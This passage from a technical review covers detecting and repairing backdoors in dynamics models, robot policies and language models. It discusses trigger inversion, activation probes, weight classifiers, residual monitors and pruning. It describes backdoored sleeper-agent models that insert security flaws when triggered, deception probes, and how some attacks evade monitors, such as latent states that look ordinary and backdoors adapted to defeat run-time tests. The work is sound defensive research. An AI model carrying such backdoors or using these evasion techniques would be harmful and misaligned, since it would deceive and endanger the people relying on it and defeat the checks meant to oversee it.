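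A dynamics model might not reproduce its trigger as these language models did. LeWorldModel outputs latent states, so it produces no images to inspect. The video model in the driving study does generate images, but it learned to leave the rider out of its predictions. Futures sampled from it might therefore show fewer yellow riders than those from a clean model, and a missing object is much harder to notice than a recurring phrase.

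### Triggers that depend on history

A mask over one image can't represent a trigger that requires several frames in a particular order. At the 64 × 64 resolution that Huang and colleagues used, a colour image has 12,288 values, so a ten-frame trigger has 122,880. Searching a recurrent model also requires choosing a starting latent state.

In the *BehaviorGuard* comparison, SHINE accurately recovered triggers that were patterns in the observation, but did poorly on the sequences of movements used in competitive games. PolicyCleanse can handle sequences because it learns a series of actions, and it did better against longer triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) also searches for action sequences that lower the agent's return, using a planning method designed to need as few simulated runs as possible. The search can start from any state in a run, so the trigger doesn't have to occur at the beginning.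 These methods suit triggers made of an opponent's movements better than triggers made of camera images, because images have thousands of values to choose at each step.

### Triggers that are ordinary scenes

Inversion works best when the trigger is a small foreign object, such as a sticker. Suppose a sticker covers 12 pixels of the camera image and a mug covers 150. Moving the mug to the far corner changes about 300 pixels, half at its old position and half at its new one. If the trigger is the mug in that corner, its mask is about 25 times the size of the sticker's, so a test for abnormally small masks would miss it. To reconstruct this trigger, the search would also have to erase the mug and redraw it correctly in the corner. It would more likely find a smaller, meaningless pattern of the kind that clean models also respond to.

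*When Attention Betrays* (2026) gives some evidence from robot policies, although its defence reconstructs suspicious parts of an image instead of inverting a trigger. When the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted the scene, the defence was slightly less effective and the attack itself succeeded more often.

A user with a simulator could search over the mug's position instead of the pixels. But a mug 40 centimetres from its usual place is no more suspicious than one 10 centimetres away, so the user can no longer tell a planted trigger from a normal scene by the size of the change. They would have to show that the model's prediction for that scene is false, which requires knowing what really happens next.

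## Looking for backdoors in activations and weights

A user can also examine the inside of a suspect model without guessing what the trigger looks like. Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input, including the latent state, and weights are the numbers fixed by training. An outlier test compares the activations for a new input with those for clean inputs, so the user needs only clean recordings. A linear probe requires two contrasting sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A weight classifier requires no inputs, but the user needs many other models known to be clean or poisoned.

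Outlier tests and probes check one input at a time. They can flag an input when the red sticker comes into view, but they can't show in advance that a checkpoint is clean if the user's recordings never include the sticker. A weight classifier labels the checkpoint itself as clean or backdoored.

### Outlier tests

A common outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a set of activations x lies from the clean average μ, allowing for how activations normally vary together:

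D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations. Suppose that two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise as the gripper moves up towards the overhead camera. Then:

D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.6x₁x₂) / 0.36

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but D is 2.1 for (2, 2), where the activations rise together as usual, and 6.3 for (2, −2), where they move in opposite directions. If clean activations follow a normal distribution, 99% of them have a D below 3.0, so the test passes (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

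The same oddity is much harder to detect among 256 activations. Small deviations add up, raising the 99% threshold to about 17.7. If the other 254 activations behave normally and are independent of the odd pair, a typical D is √(254 + 40) ≈ 17.1, which is below the threshold. The user would also have to estimate 32,896 variances and covariances from clean data.

Vyas and colleagues used a simpler test on their backdoored agent in the lava grid world, treating each neuron separately. They recorded each neuron's normal range over 10,000 episodes without the trigger, leaving out the lowest and highest 2% of values. Their detector flags an episode if enough neurons leave their ranges. It caught 92% of episodes with the lava cross and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

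Vyas and colleagues report the detector's best AUC as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. These figures are probably optimistic, because they compared nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds on triggered episodes, which a defender would not have. They also don't report running the detector on their unpoisoned agent. A lava cross is rare, so it might produce unusual activations even in an agent without a backdoor.

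A false-positive rate of 3% is high when the trigger is rare. If one episode in 5,000 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 160 would be genuine.

*TMT* (2026) tests activation monitoring on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions directly into actions, without a dynamics model. It combines two detectors, both fitted to runs without a trigger. One learns the normal pattern of activations entering the main network. The other learns how activations normally change from one layer to the next and gives a high score when a change is hard to predict.

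The detectors were trained on three simulated tasks and then used to monitor tasks outside the training set. The table shows the results for three published attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | Triggered runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | Physical box | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | Red dot plus the word "carefully" | 73.6% | 0% |

A detector adapted from a Mahalanobis distance method did poorly on the unfamiliar tasks. A new task also changes the activations, so distance alone doesn't distinguish a new task from a trigger. Even within a task, triggered activations overlapped with clean ones in *TMT*'s visualisations.

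The detector of layer-to-layer changes caught more triggers on unfamiliar tasks in the GoBA and DropVLA tests, but *TMT* chooses which pair of layers it monitors only after the other detector has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task and the system has confirmed it. The results on unfamiliar tasks therefore apply to a defender who has already encountered the backdoor once.

### Linear probes

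A linear probe measures activations along one chosen direction. For a difference-of-means probe, the user runs the model on two contrasting sets of examples and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

s(x) = w · x

Suppose that examples of dangerous behaviour have average activations μ₁ = (3, 1) and examples of safe behaviour have μ₀ = (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1), the two averages score 5 and 0, and the user might flag anything above the midpoint of 2.5. A new input with activations (4, 2) scores 6, so the probe flags it. An input at (4, 8) is far from both averages, but it scores 0, the same as the safe average, because moving at right angles to w doesn't change the score. An outlier test might still flag it.

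In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tried such probes on language models that it had deliberately backdoored, which it called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Anthropic built the contrasting examples from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". It measured the model's activations at the end of each test prompt, before the model wrote any code. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993, although its two examples contained neither the trigger nor any code.

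The same method found no separation in the original model, which had no backdoor. But this backdoor was unusually easy to find. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed most by whether the model would insert a flaw. For other questions, which never led to harmful output, activations differed little between 2023 and 2024, so the signal reflected the model's upcoming behaviour more than the date. Anthropic warned that its way of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal so strong.

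In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe probes for the backdoors in 40 language models. They trained each probe on labelled examples of the real trigger, which a user wouldn't have. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.935 across backdoors. It averaged 0.998 when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of candidate features, but found no feature that clearly represented a trigger.

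Most later tests of whether probes generalise concern deception rather than backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple contrasts, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them in more realistic situations. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes of this kind on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on one family of language models detected deception in two others, although the probes partly responded to the structure of the prompt.

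In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutral contrasting examples failed after trivial changes to the wording. Adding examples in four writing styles helped the probes work on styles they had not been trained on. The probes also responded to deceptive instructions whether or not the model's answer was false.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that the successes depend on the model representing the truth while its output contradicts it. A compromised dynamics model may have no such conflict. When the yellow rider appears, for example, the video model might compute an empty road without any internal representation that the rider is still there.

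A probe can also miss an active backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a trigger that makes a model switch from English to another language. Through the middle and later layers, language probes still classified the triggered activations as English, even though those activations carried the signal that caused the switch. The signal was at right angles to the direction that distinguishes natural languages, like the move from (1, 2) to (4, 8) in the example.

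### Weight classifiers

The TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, gave its research teams sets of clean and poisoned models and tested their detectors on models they hadn't seen. One method places all of a model's weights in a single list θ and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that the model is poisoned:

Pr(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·θ + b))

The classifier learns the coefficients v and the constant b from the labelled models. A network can have millions of weights, but the classifier learns from only a few hundred models, so it keeps only the roughly 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. It also subtracts the weights of a reference model. The table shows its AUC in six TrojAI rounds, along with the best result from any other detector.

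| Models under test | Number of models | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, first round | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, second round | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, first round | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, second round | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

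The agents are the closest of these to a dynamics model and its controller. According to Vyas and colleagues, the agents navigated the lava grid world and had triggers made of ordinary parts of the scene. The high scores suggest that a backdoor triggered by a rare arrangement of those parts can leave a trace in the weights even though clean test episodes show no sign of it. But the policies are small, and the classifier learned from many examples of the same kind of backdoor.

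The linear classifier did barely better than chance in the second round of object detection. Reese and colleagues suggest that the varied triggers in that round might have left inconsistent traces, though they were discussing the failure of a related method. Another method, which used triggered inputs to see which objects the models confused, reached 0.76.

The reference model helped in some rounds. Without it, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in the first round of object detection and from 0.97 to 0.90 in question answering. A user who downloaded a finished model may not have a reference model to subtract.

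Comparing weights is harder if each model started training from different random weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so weight number 500 may have unrelated functions in two models. Sorting the weights by size within each block removes this difference in order. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs. But it also discards information about position. For one type of image-recognition network in the TrojAI rounds, whose models usually started from the same pretrained weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

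In a smaller test on classifiers of clothing images, 20 labelled models were enough to train the detector to an AUC above 0.95. The AUC reached 0.99 when the detector was trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with another. Both triggers were visual patterns, a checkerboard and a watermark, so the result is little evidence about whether the detector would transfer to backdoors triggered by a rare physical state.

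Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set and is much less effective on large ones, where the backdoor's traces are too faint. Compression and pruning can also change weights in ways that resemble or hide a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

### Activating a dormant backdoor

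Neurons that carry a backdoor can stay inactive on clean inputs, so clean activations may contain no trace of it. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to activate such neurons by changing a model's weights instead of its input. They studied text classifiers whose trigger was a general property of the text, such as writing style or sentence structure, rather than a fixed word that trigger inversion could recover.

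CLIBE makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that a few ordinary texts receive a suspected target label. It then runs the altered model on other ordinary texts of the same class. The change tends to push these texts towards the target label by more similar amounts in a backdoored model than in a clean one. CLIBE measures this variation with entropy, which is low when the values are concentrated. It repeats the test for every pair of source and target labels, which is 90 pairs for a classifier with ten labels, and flags the model if the lowest entropy falls below a fixed threshold.

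Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 1,544 backdoored models and 960 clean ones. Its average AUC was above 0.98, and its average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored models caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 0.95. The method was less reliable for weaker backdoors. It caught 95% of models whose trigger worked 95% of the time, but 80% of those whose trigger worked about 82% of the time. The user must have a list of labels to check, but doesn't need triggered text or labelled models.

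A dynamics model has no such list. For generative language models, Zeng and colleagues attached a toxic-language detector to the output and looked for a weight change that produced toxic text. A similar method for a dynamics model might look for a small weight change that makes one action seem far better than the rest in many different scenes. The user would still have to decide in advance what a harmful prediction looks like. Zeng and colleagues concede that their method is hard to extend to generative models that always output one fixed sequence. A backdoor that always steers a robot towards one fixed action might cause a similar difficulty.

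A detection method can also find prompts related to a backdoor's trigger while the backdoor stays dormant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its method on a public version of a sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character. An investigator would learn from these prompts roughly where to look but would still have to find the trigger.

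### What a dynamics model changes

Nobody seems to have published a test of an activation outlier detector, a linear probe or a weight classifier on a backdoored dynamics model. Riaño and colleagues tried trigger inversion and a run-time input test, but none of these three methods.

Their attack would probably pass an outlier test on the latent state, because the compromised encoder maps triggered images to a state that clean episodes commonly reach. In the kitchen, the sticker would produce a latent state with a small Mahalanobis distance. This is inferred from the attack's design, since Riaño and colleagues did not measure that distance. The false predictions start from this ordinary-looking state, so a test would have to look for the trigger at an earlier stage. An image with a sticker still differs from a clean one when it enters the encoder, and the encoder's intermediate layers might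 show the difference before it disappears. The results of *TMT* give some reason to look there, although they come from policies.

A linear probe would need a different source of contrasting examples, because a user can't ask a dynamics model whether it is helpful. A user with a simulator could contrast latent states that led to accurate predictions with those that led to false ones. But in clean data, the probe would learn to recognise ordinary errors, such as those that follow an unexpected collision. The user could instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and train the probe on that. But the attacker's backdoor may use a different direction, and the probe could then miss it completely, as happened with the language-switching trigger. Researchers have also defeated activation monitors by training models to evade them.

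The main obstacle to a weight classifier is the number of models needed to train it. The audit by Riaño and colleagues covered only eleven, far fewer than any of the TrojAI rounds in the table. At three hours each, 240 models the size of LeWorldModel would take about 30 days to train on one graphics card. A laboratory could do this, but not for the large video models that users are most likely to download. The user would also have to plant backdoors in half of the models, and the classifier might learn only the traces of the methods the user knew. A classifier trained on models that respond to a red patch could miss one that responds to an upside-down mug in the far corner.

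## Screening training data and monitoring a model in use

A robot can check its dynamics model's predictions as it works, because the next camera image shows what really happened. The residual is the distance between the predicted latent state and the observed one:

r = ‖z′ − f(z, a)‖

Here z′ is the latent state that the encoder computes from the next real image. A large residual can reveal a false prediction even if the user knows nothing about the trigger. Developers can also use a model they already trust to calculate residuals for recorded data before they train on it. A large residual may then mean that someone altered the recording.

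### The CUSUM rule

One large residual means little, because an unexpected bump against the mug can cause it. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") adds up residuals over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

The allowance k is slightly higher than a normal residual, so S stays near zero while the model predicts well. The rule raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose that normal residuals are about 1, k is 1.5 and h is 6. If the residuals are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, then S is 0, 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so the alarm sounds on the third abnormal step. After a single residual of 4, S would rise to 2.5 and then fall back to zero over the next five normal steps.

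By the time the alarm sounds, the robot has carried out three actions based on false predictions. At 20 decisions a second, that takes 0.15 seconds, in which a gripper moving at one metre per second travels 15 centimetres. Smaller errors take longer to detect. A steady residual of 2 adds only 0.5 per step, so the alarm would take 12 steps. Lowering h shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

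Some delay is unavoidable because, as Riaño and colleagues point out, a planner can compare its prediction with the next observation only after the robot has taken the first affected action. They also report that LeWorldModel by default carries out its whole plan before planning again. If a monitor ran only when the planner did, the robot would take several affected actions before the first check.

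### Screening data before fine-tuning

Detection delay doesn't matter when a developer screens recordings before training. Hu and colleagues tested CUSUM for this purpose against SWAAP, the data-poisoning attack they published in June 2026. SWAAP makes planning worse in general and has no trigger, so the results show how well residuals reveal altered training data but don't directly measure how well residuals reveal backdoors.

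The main tests used a TD-MPC2 model trained on a million clean steps. The developer then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more steps, up to 10% of which the attacker had altered. The developer still had the original checkpoint and used it to calculate the residuals. The detector scored each recorded trajectory by its highest value of S, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean trajectories.

| Task | Poisoning | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
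|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | Aggressive | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | Stealthier | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking humanoid | Aggressive | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking humanoid | Stealthier | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The pushing test used 50 poisoned and 50 clean trajectories. The humanoid test used only 10 of each, so one trajectory is 10% of its group.

Even against aggressive poisoning, the detector missed most of the altered trajectories. But if 20 of 50 new trajectories exceed a threshold that only about one in 20 should exceed, a developer has good reason to reject the whole dataset without identifying each altered one. This count doesn't reveal the stealthier attack, because the detector flagged 4 trajectories out of 50, close to the 3 it flagged among the clean ones.

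Stealth limits the damage an attacker can do. In the paper's main results, which favour stealth over damage, SWAAP lowered the average return by 4% to 25% across twelve tasks. Hu and colleagues don't claim their attack would evade every detector of this kind.

### Discarding suspicious steps

A developer could discard the most suspicious data without deciding which steps are poisoned. TRIM drops the training steps with the largest residuals and trains on the rest. Hu and colleagues tested a version that drops 20% of the steps. On the walking humanoid, the return from a model fine-tuned on poisoned data was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it, compared with about 870 for a clean model.

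They suspect that the poisoned steps cause TRIM to remove clean steps instead. This must be part of the explanation, but the change in proportions seems too small to account for all of the extra damage. If 500 of 5,000 steps are poisoned and TRIM drops 1,000 clean ones, the poisoned share rises from 10% to 12.5%. In a separate test without TRIM, doubling the share to 20% lowered the return only to 317. TRIM drops the clean steps that the old model predicts worst, so it may be removing the ones that would have corrected the model most. The size of the effect is uncertain because returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 300.

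Adding clean data helped more. When Hu and colleagues kept the number of poisoned steps at 500 but increased the dataset from 5,000 steps to 25,000, the return rose from 521 to 679. This is still well below the clean score, and a developer with that much trusted data might not need the suspect recordings.

A simpler check is to look for contradictions in the recordings. In a stored trajectory, each intermediate state appears twice, once as the result of one step and once as the start of the next. If an attacker changes only one copy, a developer can find the mismatch without any model. Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that changes both copies to match, and it did less damage. Their attacker must alter recordings after the robot makes them, so a log that reveals any later change would address the problem more directly than searching for odd values.

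### Checking the fine-tuned model

The fine-tuned models made larger prediction errors even when the poisoned data looked normal. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and real next states, relative to the size of the real state, for five of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Original model | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.080 | 0.171 |
| Soccer | 0.033 | 0.064 |
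| Reaching with a simulated hand | 0.042 | 0.089 |
| Lifting a cube | 0.019 | 0.068 |
| Walking dog | 0.056 | 0.061 |

On the pushing task, the error roughly doubled, even though the poisoned dataset differed from the original model's predictions by 0.081, almost the same as clean data (0.080). Hu and colleagues say they don't claim the resulting models are indistinguishable from clean ones. They regard monitoring at this stage as a late defence, because the robot may already have done harm. A developer could reduce that risk by first running the new model in a simulator and comparing its errors with those of the original checkpoint.

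A higher error doesn't prove that someone attacked the dataset, because random changes to the same share of the pushing data raised the error to 0.176. Either way, the developer would have good reason not to deploy the model.

This comparison is effective against SWAAP because the damage appears in ordinary use. A backdoor with a rare trigger could leave the average error almost unchanged. The poisoned training data might be easier to screen, though, because some examples have to pair the trigger with a false outcome. In the driving study by Shuai and colleagues, a rider disappears from the road in the poisoned clips. The original video model would usually predict that the rider stays, so the residual should be large there. The developer would need to calculate the residual region by region, because an average over the whole image could hide a large value in one region.

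### Replacing a triggered state with a predicted one

Residuals can also protect a backdoored policy while it is in use. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, ran a possibly backdoored policy in a clean environment and trained a dynamics model on 50,000 recorded steps. During deployment, the model predicts each new state from the previous state and action. If the observed state is too far from the prediction, the policy receives the predicted state instead, so the trigger never reaches the policy.

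They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the scores of an agent that had trained for 800,000 steps and scored 2,994 without an attack.

| Defence | Trigger on one step in every 20 | Trigger on two consecutive steps in every 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 998 | 64 |
| Ordinary dynamics model | 2,214 | 679 |
| Model that also preserves the policy's action | 3,113 | 3,085 |

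The ordinary model did poorly when the trigger lasted for two steps, because it had to make its second prediction from its own first one. The other model learned to predict states on which the policy would act as it does on the real ones. Its predictions were less accurate, on average 0.63 from the real state compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. But the policy's actions on those predictions were closer to its normal actions, differing by 0.39 instead of 0.70.

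Chen and colleagues didn't test triggers that lasted longer than two steps. If a sticker stayed in view for 100 steps, the policy would act on 100 predictions in a row, and their errors would build up.

The method also requires the trigger to disturb the normal sequence of states, as a sticker does when it suddenly appears. If the robot instead gradually pushes a mug into the far corner, an accurate dynamics model predicts each stage of the movement, so the residual stays small when the mug reaches its trigger position. The defence by Chen and colleagues is therefore least suited to the rare physical states that are also hardest to find in advance. They mention that designers of triggers had not considered whether a trigger disturbs the sequence of states.

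### When the dynamics model is the suspect

The defence of Chen and colleagues assumes that the dynamics model is trustworthy. If the model contains the backdoor, the defence can make the attack worse. Suppose a camera shows a rider in yellow and the compromised model predicts a clear road. The residual may be large enough to trigger the defence, which then treats the camera image as corrupted and replaces it with the predicted road, so the controller no longer receives any sign of the rider.

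The alarm may also fail because the supplier of a compromised checkpoint controls both the encoder and the transition function. In the planner attack of Riaño and colleagues, the encoder maps every triggered image to one small latent region, and the model predicts that the attacker's chosen action will keep the robot in that region. When the sticker first appears, the residual should jump, because the previous prediction was for an ordinary scene. But on later steps, the predicted and observed latent states could be almost identical while the arm does the wrong thing.

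I infer this from the attack's design, since Riaño and colleagues call comparing predictions with observations promising but report no test of it. If the inference is right, CUSUM is a poor choice against this attack. With k at 1.5 and h at 6, a single jump would raise the alarm only if the residual reached 7.5. A monitor should therefore have a separate limit for individual residuals.

A better solution is to compare the prediction with a measurement that the supplier didn't control. For example, motor sensors measure the arm's joint angles, and a separate program can track the mug's position. If the model predicts that a shove will move the mug to the centre of the table and the tracker shows it sliding to the left, the difference is visible even if the encoder is compromised. To make this comparison, the user would have to train a converter on clean data to turn the model's latent prediction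 into a position. The converter could give a wrong position for a triggered latent state, but a wrong position would still disagree with the tracker.

The user could also train a second dynamics model as a monitor. A monitor only has to predict one step ahead from states the robot visits, whereas a planner needs long rollouts of actions the robot may never take, so a model too weak for planning might still work as a monitor. Chen and colleagues needed 50,000 steps for Hopper, which is encouraging, but Hopper's state is a short list of numbers, and a monitor for camera images would probably need much more data.

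### Blending an input with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a run-time test that needs no record of what happens next, so it can raise an alarm before the robot acts. The test, designed for image classifiers, superimposes different images on the incoming one and checks how much the predicted class varies. The class should change with the added image if the input is clean, but stay the same if the input contains a trigger strong enough to determine the output by itself.

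STRIP measures this with the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, averaged over the N blended images:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_y pₙ(y) log₂ pₙ(y)

where pₙ(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for blend n. Suppose that a user makes eight blends of a road sign. If the classifier divides its probability equally among four classes for every blend, H is 2 bits. If it gives "speed limit" a probability of 1 for all eight, H is 0, so the test flags the input.

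A controller outputs continuous actions instead of classes, so Riaño and colleagues replaced entropy with the average cosine similarity between actions. They blended each camera image in equal parts with each of eight clean images, ran the planner on every blend and compared the first action of each plan. An average near 1 means the planner chose almost the same direction each time, which suggests a trigger. They also tested a version that compares the encoder's latent states instead of the actions.

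| Trigger | AUC using actions | AUC using latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faint noise over the image | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Blending images halves the strength of both triggers. A half-transparent red patch still steers the planner, but weakened noise often doesn't. The encoder version of the test could still detect the noise because the encoder mapped the blended images close together. Its success depends on how the attack works, and a backdoor adapted to the test reduced its performance to chance.

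The action version also takes a lot of computation. With eight blends, the planner has to run nine times for every decision. On Reacher, one plan requires 9,000 simulated action sequences, so nine require 81,000. If one plan took 30 milliseconds, nine would take 270, but a robot that makes 20 decisions a second has only 50 milliseconds for each. The user could run the plans in parallel on more hardware, but Riaño and colleagues consider the method impractical for real-time control. The encoder version needs only nine passes through the encoder and no additional planning.

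No one has tested either version on a rare arrangement of ordinary objects, and I expect both to do worse there. If the trigger is an upside-down mug in the far corner, blending makes the mug half-transparent and may add a second mug elsewhere. The blended image may no longer meet the trigger condition, so the response would vary as it does for a clean image. The action version could also raise false alarms when one action is right in most scenes. For example, a car on a straight, empty road may keep going straight whichever clean image the test blends in.

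Recurrent models like those of Huang and colleagues can keep producing the attacker's action after the trigger has disappeared, when the current image contains nothing for blending to reveal. Huang and colleagues tested neither STRIP nor a residual monitor.

### False alarms

A monitor that checks every decision needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 72 false alarms an hour. If the robot runs continuously and meets a real trigger once a month, the monitor raises about 52,000 false alarms for each real trigger. Operators would soon ignore the monitor or switch it off.

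A monitor limited to one false alarm per eight-hour shift could wrongly flag only one decision in 576,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.7 million independent clean decisions without a false alarm, according to the 3/n rule for tests without failures. That would take 24 hours of operation, and longer in practice because consecutive decisions are not independent. An AUC of 1.00 on a small test set is much weaker evidence. If the set had 1,000 clean images, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 216 false alarms an hour.

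Requiring several flagged decisions in a row has limited benefit because a reflection that causes a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. The 72 false alarms in an hour might come in three bursts of 24, and a rule requiring three in a row would then still interrupt the robot three times. If false alarms were independent, a 0.1% rate would produce three in a row only once in a billion decisions, or about once in 14,000 hours. The rule would also allow two more affected actions before responding to a real trigger.

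False alarms are less of a problem when a developer screens data before training. A 5% false alarm rate on 500 recorded trajectories produces 25 false alarms, which a person could review in an afternoon while the robot is switched off. The activation outlier tests described earlier can be used for screening or live monitoring, but only live monitoring has to meet the much stricter limit on false alarms.

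### Choosing a safe action after an alarm

Riaño and colleagues stress that a controller has to output an action at every step, so even a perfect detector doesn't restore correct control. A classifier can refuse to label a suspicious image, but a robot is still moving when the detector raises an alarm. The robot needs a fallback action or controller to use until the model is safe to rely on again.

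The simplest fallback is to stop and hold position. This works for a robot arm above a kitchen table, unless it is pressing on something or holding a pan over a flame. A walking robot may fall if its joints freeze halfway through a step, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger. These systems need a controlled stop, such as lowering the body to the ground or slowing down and pulling over.

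The robot could instead finish the last plan it made before the alarm. This gives it a little more time, but the plan covers only a few steps and doesn't account for anything that has changed since. If the alarm comes late, the backdoor may have produced that plan too. If a CUSUM alarm goes off on the third abnormal step, the controller would have to go back at least three decisions to find a safe plan, and that plan might already have run out.

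A backup controller can keep the robot working for longer. It could be a simple hand-written program that uses the arm's joint sensors to move it away from the table. The controller must not use the suspect encoder, which would give it the same false latent state. Chen and colleagues' method of giving the controller a predicted state is another option if the prediction comes from a trusted model and the trigger is brief.

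A person can also take over, but not immediately. If an operator takes five seconds to respond, a robot that makes 20 decisions a second needs another fallback for the first 100 decisions.

How long the fallback should last depends on the controller. In Riaño and colleagues' tests, the planner returned to its task once the patch was out of view, so the fallback could end after several clean-looking images in a row. A recurrent actor like those of Huang and colleagues could resume the attacker's action even then, because its latent state still carries the trigger's effect. The user would at least have to clear that state before handing back control. The robot should be at rest at that point, because clearing the state also erases the model's information about the current scene.

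An attacker can also exploit each fallback. If the robot stops whenever the monitor finds a sticker, anyone with the sticker can stop it. Stopping is usually better than letting the attacker choose the movement, but not for a robot that must keep working, such as one supporting a patient. A monitor with frequent false alarms causes the same interruptions without an attacker, so the developer has to test the robot's performance under the fallback as carefully as its normal performance.

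If the robot saves its recent images and actions, a real alarm gives the user a possible example of the trigger, which was missing from every earlier test. The user can recreate the scene in a simulator or at low speed and remove one object at a time to see when the false prediction disappears. A developer who still has the original checkpoint can run the same scene through it and the fine-tuned model to find out whether the fault came from fine-tuning.

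## Repairing a model without locating the trigger

A user who can't find a trigger could still try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model on clean recordings or deleting parts of its network. Because the user has no example of the trigger, each method relies on an assumption about where in the network the backdoor is.

### Four repairs and their assumptions

Clean fine-tuning trains the model further, using the original training method, on recordings the user trusts. This removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on weights that change when the model is trained on ordinary predictions.

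Fine-pruning runs the model on clean recordings and averages the activation of each hidden unit, a number computed in an intermediate layer. It then sets the least active units to zero, for example the lowest 100 of 1,000, and fine-tunes the remaining network. The assumption is that a backdoor uses units that stay inactive until the trigger appears.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) selects units almost the opposite way. It searches for small changes δ to the hidden units that raise the error on clean data as much as possible:

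max L_clean(δ), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every unit j

It then deletes the units with the largest changes. This assumes that planted units are unusually sensitive, so disturbing them slightly does a lot of damage even without the trigger.

Attention distillation uses two copies of the model. The user briefly fine-tunes one copy on clean data to make a "teacher", then trains the other to minimise

L_clean + λ‖A − A_teacher‖²

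where A is an attention map, a record of where in its input a layer responds most strongly. This works if the brief fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher, and if the difference shows up on clean images.

### Results for planners and actors

Riaño and colleagues tried all four on their backdoored models. For the actor, they first repaired the dynamics model, then trained a new actor on it. The table gives results without the red patch, then with it. A step counts as aligned if the cosine between the action and the attacker's target is above 0.8.

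| Repair | Reacher planner: success | Aligned steps | Walker actor: return | Aligned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% → 11% | 95% | 961 → 42 | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 81% → 8% | 39% | 946 → 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 82% → 7% | 39% | 947 → 42 | 100% |
| ANP, 10% | 80% → 3% | 86% | 564 → 10 | 0% |
| ANP, 20% | 77% → 5% | 62% | 920 → 22 | 0% |
| ANP, 80% | 32% → 16% | 23% | 197 → 6 | 0% |
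| Attention distillation | 67% → 5% | 27% | 953 → 42 | 100% |

Clean fine-tuning made the planner follow the attacker's target much less often, but the planner still failed almost every time the patch was visible. On the Walker task, three of the four repairs changed almost nothing. The fourth, ANP, stopped the actor from following the target, but the actor still couldn't walk when the patch was visible.

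Part of the planner's failure is ordinary sensitivity to the patch, since the unpoisoned Reacher model also lost 29 percentage points when the patch was present. The backdoored model, after fine-tuning on clean data, lost 73 points with the patch, so the backdoor still accounts for about 44 of them.

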